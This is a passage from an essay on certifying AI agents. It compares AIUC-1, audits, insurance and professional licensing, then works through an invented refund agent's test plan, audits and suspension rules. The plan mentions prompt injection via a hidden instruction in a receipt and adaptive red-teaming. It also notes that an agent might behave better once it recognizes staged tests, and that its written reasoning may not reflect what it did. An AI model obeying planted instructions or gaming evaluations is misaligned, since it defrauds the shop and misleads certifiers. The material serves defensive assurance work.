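Assessing every use separately takes a lot of work. Suppose a bank runs 200 agents and wants a yearly certificate for each. At four weeks per assessment, the shortest time Sigman gives, the bank would have about 15 assessments under way at any moment, and at eight weeks about 31. Renewals may go faster than first assessments, but updates during the year would require more assessments. Desai warns that if assurance is too expensive for small developers, it will leave gaps across the market.

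Some questions about a model have the same answer for every use. If the bank's 200 agents run on three models, it makes more sense to test the three models than the 200 agents for knowledge of how to build a biological weapon. Instructing an agent to discuss only mortgages does not remove that knowledge, and a determined user may find a way around the instruction. A model's developer also has access to its training data and internal workings, which an examiner of a bank's mortgage assistant usually lacks.

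A stronger argument is that some harm can happen before there is any use to certify. While a developer is still testing a model, thieves could steal its weights, or an employee could misuse the model inside the company. Certifying a repair agent would not affect either event, and criminals running a stolen model would not apply for a certificate. These dangers call for examining the developer's security and internal rules.

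The White House and some of the largest AI companies announced an accord on September 29, 2026, under which, as Desai describes it, developers are to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to judge whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board oversees the findings. The accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide them, but that does not change what the accord leaves undefined.

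Other proposals would give the state a larger role. Under some, a government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organizations that compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield has developed this idea as "regulatory markets." LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would still choose their own auditors. It would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, because insurers could lose money if they misjudged the risk.

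AIUC's founders make a similar argument, but compulsory insurance would prevent a developer from going without cover. It would work best for losses that an insurer can afford to pay. If an insurer has $500 million and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer can lose only 1% of the total, so it has much less reason than society does to guard against the disaster. Theft of a dangerous model could cost more than any insurer has, and direct rules about security seem better suited to it.

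UL, the successor to the insurers' old electrical laboratory, certifies AI products under UL 3115, a standard that applies to many kinds of product on top of the existing safety rules for each kind. According to AI CERTs' *UL 3115*, the company published the standard in October 2025 and grants certificates for three years, with a check every year. Three years is a long time for software that can change every few weeks, but it may be reasonable for a machine whose AI doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

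Approving the company is compatible with approving the use, as British Columbia's rules for dogs from accredited schools show. In AI, ISO 42001 corresponds to the school's accreditation and AIUC-1 to the team's certificate, and Sigman recommends having both. AIUC likewise wants model providers to disclose more and give notice of changes, and each bank to assess its own configured system. The bank needs that notice because it cannot otherwise know when a model update means its agent needs retesting.

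The cost argument is also weaker if a company doesn't need outside certification for every agent. AIUC would reserve outside assessment for cases such as when an agent has substantial authority, when it affects critical operations, or when the institution lacks its own independent experts. If only 10 of the bank's 200 agents can move money or change customers' accounts, the bank could certify those 10 and have its own staff check the rest. This would cut its yearly outside assessments by 95%, though it would have to watch for harmless agents that later gain new powers.

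### Licensing an agent like a professional

AIUC-1 mostly follows the model of a software audit. The alternative, which *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* considers, is to license AI systems the way human operators are licensed, with tests, hours of experience and continued monitoring. Such a license would also cover skill at the job, which AIUC-1 does not.

The supervised start is the easiest part to borrow. The apartment company could have an employee approve all of the repair agent's orders in the first month, then only those above $100, and finally only those above $400. At each step, it would compare the agent's errors with those of an experienced employee before giving the agent more authority.

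Requirements for hours of experience are harder to carry over to AI agents. A person who has worked 1,000 hours has usually seen a winter, a holiday rush and a few emergencies. A thousand copies of an agent can work 1,000 hours in a single hour in May, and none of them will have handled a pipe that burst in a frost. The total number of hours would therefore mean little, and a license would have to require experience of particular seasons, customers and rare events.

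Written exams have a similar weakness. A doctor who passes a medical exam has many abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient in the waiting room has collapsed. Examiners can take these abilities for granted because nearly everyone who can pass also has them. An AI model may pass without them, so its examiners would have to test much that human licensing exams leave out, including whether it knows when to ask for help. Professionals can lose their licenses for taking on work beyond their competence, but Rabanser and colleagues found that AI agents often could not tell their successes from their failures.

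The threat of losing a license usually makes lawyers behave, but there is little reason to expect an agent to be more careful because its certificate is at risk. The penalty therefore has to fall on the vendor or the company that uses the agent. A vendor could also change a few instructions, rename the agent and apply again, whereas a lawyer who loses a license cannot return as a different person. An issuer would need to record which agents were derived from earlier ones, and ask what the vendor had done about the fault that ended the earlier certificate.

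A professional license starts with a narrow permission and widens it as the holder completes supervised work. This sequence suits AI agents well, but the exams and disciplinary rules were designed for people and would need to be redesigned.

### Failures after approval

AIUC has given more thought to recording failures than many certifiers of animals have. Its reply to the Financial Stability Board defines an incident as an event in which AI causes or materially contributes to harm, financial loss, a breach of the law, an unauthorized action or a similar failure. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, for example because a safeguard worked. If the repair agent tried to book 30 plumbers for one tap and the spending limit stopped it after the second, the company would record a near miss.

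AIUC would have institutions classify each event in the same way. They would record whether the agent took an unauthorized action, made a mistake within its authority or failed to pass a problem to a person. They would also record how long it took someone to notice, the consequences, the correction and the result of any reassessment. Guide dog records usually contain no near misses, such as a dog almost stepping in front of a car.

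In the same document, AIUC prefers records of what an agent did to records of its written reasoning. It argues that the reasoning may not reflect the steps the model took, and so can give false assurance. A useful log would include the information the agent received, each use of a tool, the permissions it exercised and any human approval. Relying on records of actions is a good rule for deciding what happened in an incident, but during testing examiners still need the written reasoning to look for signs of evaluation awareness.

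Much less is known about how certified agents have performed. AIUC does not appear to publish how many applicants fail, how many certificates it has suspended or withdrawn, or how many certified agents have caused an incident. There is no well-known case of a withdrawn AIUC-1 certificate. This may be because the scheme began only in 2025 and the agents have done well so far, or because vendors fixed their problems privately or let their certificates lapse.

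AIUC seems to recognize the value of negative results. It suggested that an assurance record should show whether a system is approved, restricted, suspended or retired. It also asked the Financial Stability Board to publish a case in which a company delayed, restricted or rejected an AI system because the evidence was inadequate, but it did not offer a case of its own.

As an insurer, AIUC will collect claims, a kind of failure data that guide dog schools lack. A paid claim is hard to dismiss because someone had to show a loss. But claims leave out small losses, harm that nobody traces to the agent, and incidents that a vendor settles quietly to keep its premium down. If a policy pays only for losses above $50,000, an agent could overcharge thousands of people by $10 each without producing a claim. AIUC would therefore need ordinary incident reports as well as claims. It could publish yearly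 totals of both without naming customers, as a guide dog school could for withdrawals.

Such totals would also help show whether the certificate predicts anything. The obvious test is to compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones cause a serious loss in a year. A researcher would need to follow about 1,100 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Careful vendors are also more likely to apply for a certificate, so their agents might have done better than others even without one. AIUC could avoid this problem by comparing agents that barely passed with agents that barely failed, if it kept track of the ones it turned away.

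## A worked example: certifying an AI agent to handle refunds

The retailer in this example, its agent and all the figures about them are invented, but the type of product is real. On November 30, 2026, Amazon Web Services launched customer service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Suppose an American online retailer of shoes and clothes receives 10,000 refund requests a day and wants an outside issuer to certify an AI agent to handle them.

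### The certificate

The closest published model is a draft for financial firms by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, whose first author used to head a US bank regulator. Their "profile" covers one deployed agent. It records how independently the agent works, where, what it may and may not do, and what contains it. AIUC, in its reply to the Financial Stability Board, defines an operating envelope in similar terms and adds users, data, monitoring and rules for passing problems to a person. A certificate for the refund agent could combine the two:

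| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Configured system | One model version, the instructions dated November 16, 2026, read-only access to orders, a card refund tool, no memory between conversations |
| Permitted | Refunds to the original card, within 30 days of delivery, up to $150 per order |
| Prohibited | Payments to any other account, gift cards, changes to customer records |
| Users and languages | US customers with an order number, in English or Spanish |
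| Human supervisor | A trained employee approves refunds above $100 and takes over when a customer asks |
| Limits in the payment software | $150 per order, and $600,000 a day for all refunds together |
| Test standard | At most one unauthorized refund per 1,000 cases, and at least 95% of cases handled correctly, each with 95% confidence |
| Valid | February 1 to April 30, 2027, or until a material change |

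An unauthorized refund here means any attempt to pay a refund that the shop's rules do not allow, even if the payment software blocks it. The software can enforce the $150 limit, but it can't verify that a customer sent the shoes back, so most of the testing is for mistakes on refunds within the limit.

The supervisor also has a legal deadline. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or schedule a callback. Fines can reach $5,000 per violation. The issuer should therefore test the handoff at the busiest hour, when supervisors are most likely to miss the deadline.

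Both of Hsu and colleagues' example profiles expire after one month. This certificate lasts three months, a compromise for an agent that handles small sums, but a material change ends it sooner.

### Drawing the test from real requests

The inspection company TÜV Austria tests AI systems on samples from their intended use. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) described the company's certificate as the first on the market to cover the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), the company and its partners require a developer to describe how cases arise, what conditions an input must meet, and how to draw a sample, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

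The issuer then draws 3,000 requests at random from the shop's last 12 months, with no more than one per customer. The sample needs to cover a full year because returns after Christmas differ from those in July. Two employees decide the correct outcome of each case under the shop's rules before they see what the agent does.

The agent's developer must not have trained it on these cases or on others from the same customers. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model for detecting pneumonia whose developers split 112,120 X-rays at random into training and validation images. Because the X-rays came from only 30,805 patients, many patients appeared in both groups, and the model could memorize the patients instead of learning to detect the disease. It did worse after the developers put each patient in only one group.

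An ordinary sample contains few attacks, so the issuer also writes 600 rare or hostile cases, 100 of each of six kinds:

- a hidden instruction in an attached receipt;
- a customer who claims that a supervisor has already approved the refund;
- a request for a refund on someone else's order;
- a payment tool that fails halfway through;
- order records that contradict each other;
- a supervisor who does not respond.

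The issuer reports these results separately from the ordinary ones because nobody knows what mixture of tricks real fraudsters will use. The hostile results are also likely to be worse. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, found that every model completed a smaller share of the tasks with forbidden actions than of the other tasks, by 8.8 to 20 percentage points. The models passed 84.8% to 95.2% of the checks for forbidden actions. An agent that failed one hostile case in 20 would have less than a 1% chance of passing 100 of them without a failure.

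Fixed cases also understate a fraudster's persistence, so the issuer should hire testers who change their approach when an attack fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that the value of this testing depends on how well it separates safe systems from unsafe ones. If testers would break 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones, failing to break an agent divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine. If they would break 90% of both, failing to break it provides no evidence. The issuer could estimate these rates by first giving the testers some agents with known weaknesses and some without.

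Even a perfect sample describes only the population it came from. Suppose the agent makes unauthorized refunds only to customers who aren't entitled to one, and wrongly pays one in 300 of them. If 10% of requests are unjustified, that is one unauthorized refund per 3,000 cases, comfortably within the limit. If people then share online that the shop is easy to fool, and unjustified requests rise to 40%, the rate becomes one in 750, which exceeds the limit even though nobody has changed the agent.

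### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the agent makes no unauthorized refund in the 3,000 ordinary cases. Its true rate could still be above zero, so the issuer looks for the highest rate *p* that would give a clean result at least 5% of the time in *n* independent trials. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, derives it in two lines:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

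For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which drug safety specialists use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is one in 1,000. At 10,000 cases a day, that allows up to 10 unauthorized refunds a day, costing at most $1,500, or about $550,000 a year. The real number may be much lower, but the test can't show it. To bring the bound down to one a day, the issuer would need 30,000 clean trials.

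The rule applies to each group separately. If 10% of the shop's requests are in Spanish, the sample contains about 300 of them, and 300 clean trials give a bound of only one in 100. The issuer therefore draws another 2,700 Spanish cases, bringing the whole sample to 5,700. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a paint inspection system for metal parts. If 80% of the parts are blue, the system can be 80% accurate while misjudging every red one.

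Requiring a perfect score will sometimes fail a good agent. One that makes an unauthorized refund in one case in 10,000 has a 26% chance of making at least one in 3,000 trials. The issuer could instead run about 4,750 trials and allow one failure, which would support the same bound and pass this agent 92% of the time. It must choose the rule before testing. It must also restrict retries, because an agent whose error rate is right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

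The certificate should give the sampling method and the definition of a failure next to the result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that readers can't interpret a count without them, and that some AI developers have reported 0% without stating the number of trials.

The certificate's second standard requires the agent to handle more than 95% of cases correctly, because an agent that refused every request would also make no unauthorized refunds. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this standard, the agent must handle about 2,870 of 3,000 cases correctly, or 95.7%. If an agent is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a customer who returns eight items in separate requests has only a 66% chance that all eight are handled correctly (0.95⁸). This is the pass^8 measure applied to eight different requests.

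### Why near-duplicates weaken the result

Writing 300 cases and having a model reword each one nine times is much cheaper than collecting 3,000 real ones. But the reworded cases add little information, because an agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other nine correctly too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that a group of perfectly correlated questions counts as a single observation.

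For groups of *m* similar cases whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* to estimate how many independent cases they are worth. For 300 groups of ten:

| Correlation within a group | Equivalent independent cases | Upper bound | Unauthorized refunds allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 19 |
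| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 55 |
| 1 | 300 | 1.00% | 100 |

If the agent has no failures, the issuer can't measure whether failures cluster, which makes clustering harder to correct for. The issuer would have to assume that failures are highly correlated or, better, use only one real case per customer. Even then, real requests can be near-duplicates. If 400 of the 3,000 cases concern the same faulty boot, the issuer should count them as a group.

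### The supervised trial

After the agent passes the test, it handles 500 randomly chosen requests a day for 30 days, and an employee must approve every refund before the shop pays it. The trial includes things the test may have simulated badly, such as impatient customers and slow software.

A short trial is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a control system for agents that, by default, can let some kinds of action run unattended after ten approved runs. The paper describes this threshold as 3 to 15 times too permissive. After ten clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). The system also bars 13 kinds of action from ever running unattended, however good the record.

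A clean trial may also mean the employees approved everything without looking. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking this by inserting harmless but wrong proposals, which software blocks before they take effect, and counting how many the employees catch. They also look at how long employees take to review a proposal and how often employees reject or edit one.

Suppose the shop's employees catch 80% of the planted errors. An agent right at the limit would propose about 15 unauthorized refunds in 15,000 cases, and employees would catch about 12. The chance that they would catch six or fewer is just under 5%, so the issuer can pass an agent if employees catch six or fewer. An agent ten times better would almost certainly pass. If employees caught only 40%, they would catch about six from an agent at the limit, and that agent would pass more than half the time.

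After the trial, employees approve only refunds above $100. The evidence for dropping approval of smaller refunds has to come from refunds like those that will go unreviewed, as *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) explains in its method for choosing which AI answers to release without review. Thousands of correct $20 refunds would be weak evidence that the agent handles $90 ones correctly. The issuer should also fix the $100 threshold before measuring how well it works. *READY or Not* (2026) chooses its thresholds on one set of cases and freezes them before testing on 375 others.

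### Renewal, suspension and withdrawal

During the three months the certificate is valid, auditors check 100 random cases a day, or about 3,000 a month. The issuer rechecks some of them, since the shop might prefer to find no errors.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Three or more unauthorized refunds in a month's audit | Suspend until the shop finds the cause and the agent passes a new test |
| One refund caused by a planted instruction | Suspend every copy the same day |
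| Supervisors catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | Restrict refunds to $30 until they improve |
| A material change that the shop did not report | Suspend, and withdraw if the shop hid it deliberately |
| A second failed retest, or altered records | Withdraw |

The first threshold, three errors in a month, allows for some bad luck. An agent with a true error rate of one in 10,000 would reach it in only 0.4% of months, while an agent with three times the permitted rate would reach it in 99% of months. An agent exactly at the permitted rate would be suspended in 58% of months, so a developer has good reason to aim well below that rate.

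A suspended agent can return after a repair and a retest. Withdrawal ends the certificate, and any new application must name the old agent and explain what has changed. Either way, the shop needs a plan for serving customers without the agent. If each request takes an employee six minutes, 10,000 requests a day would need 125 people working eight-hour shifts. The shop is unlikely to have that many employees to spare, so it should agree in advance which refunds can be delayed and for how long.

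Renewal can require less testing than the first certification. If nothing material has changed and the audits found no errors in 9,000 real cases, the upper bound on the error rate is already one in 3,000. The issuer could then put most of its effort into new hostile cases and a smaller sample of recent requests.

### Which changes count

AIUC defines a material change as one reasonably capable of altering the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the operating envelope or an earlier conclusion about the system. Its list, condensed in the first column, fits the refund agent well:

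| Change to | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| The model, its provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | The provider replaces the model version |
| Instructions, policies, information sources or safeguards | The return period grows from 30 to 60 days |
| Data, its sensitivity or the rights to use it | The shop adds customer records from a company it bought |
| Tools, connected systems or outside communications | The agent gets a new payment tool |
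| Identities, permissions, spending authority or approval thresholds | The limit rises from $150 to $500 |
| Memory, autonomy or delegation to other agents | The agent starts keeping notes on customers |
| Monitoring, logs, recovery or human oversight | One supervisor replaces four in the evening |
| Hosting, supply chain or a critical supplier | The shop moves to another cloud company |
| Scale, places, customers or intended use | The shop starts selling in Canada |
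| Threats, incidents, performance or newly found abilities | A trick for getting refunds spreads online |

AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, and a long list of triggers creates work for companies like it. But AIUC also recommends repeating only the affected tests if the shop can show that the rest of the system is unaffected, which reduces that work. The last row is the easiest to overlook because it can apply even when the shop has changed nothing.

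### Adding a new payment tool

Suppose some customers have closed the card they paid with, and the shop wants the agent to refund them by instant bank transfer. The agent is currently prohibited from doing this, and a transfer to the wrong account is much harder to reverse than a card refund. The certified version can keep working while the issuer tests the new version.

| Test | Repeat it? | Reason |
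|---|---|---|
| 5,700 ordinary cases | Yes, with fresh cases | The new tool's description becomes part of the model's input in every conversation |
| Hostile cases | Yes, with additions | A fraudster may supply a different bank account |
| $150 limit | Yes | The agent might pay $150 by card and $150 by transfer |
| Supervised trial | For transfers only | Employees have already checked card refunds |
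| Planted errors for supervisors | For transfers only | Supervisors must learn to spot a wrong account |
| Read-only access to orders | No, after checking the settings | The permission is the same |
| Handoff to a person | No | The staff and phone system are the same |

AIUC gives a similar hypothetical example, in which an agent attempts an unauthorized refund or picks the wrong payment tool. The evidence would include the tool's permissions and transaction limits, records of each use, and a test designed to provoke unauthorized actions.

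The ordinary cases aren't enough to show whether transfers are safe. If 5% of requests need a transfer, 3,000 cases would include only about 150, enough to support an error rate bound of one in 50. The shop also did not offer transfers before, so past requests contain no conversations about them. Most of the evidence must therefore come from the supervised trial. If employees catch 80% of errors, the shop needs 3,750 transfers without a detected error to support a bound of one in 1,000, which would take eight days at 500 transfers a day.

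### What the design takes from animal testing

The certificate covers the agent together with its supervisors, as a guide dog's certificate covers a dog and its handler. The unjustified requests serve the same purpose as the empty rooms in a detection dog test, because they show what the agent does when it should do nothing. The examiner can easily copy blind grading too, by mixing the agent's decisions with employees' decisions so that graders don't know whose work they are judging.

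The design does not use temperament. The issuer can't assume that an agent that is careful with card refunds will be careful with bank transfers, so it tests each separately and does not certify the agent as "honest" or "careful."

Some failures would still get through. The upper bound limits only the average rate of unauthorized refunds, so a fault that appears on a particular date could cause none for months and then thousands in an afternoon. If the shop normally refunds $400,000 a day, the daily limit of $600,000 would keep the extra loss that day to about $200,000. An agent that recognizes the staged cases might behave better in them than in real ones, though the audits of real cases should eventually reveal the difference.

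The audits can also miss some errors. If a customer returns a box of old shoes and the warehouse records it as a valid return, the agent, the supervisor and the auditor will all see a correct refund. If a customer who is owed a refund gives up before entering an order number, the 10,000 cases won't include that customer, so no one will count the missed refund.
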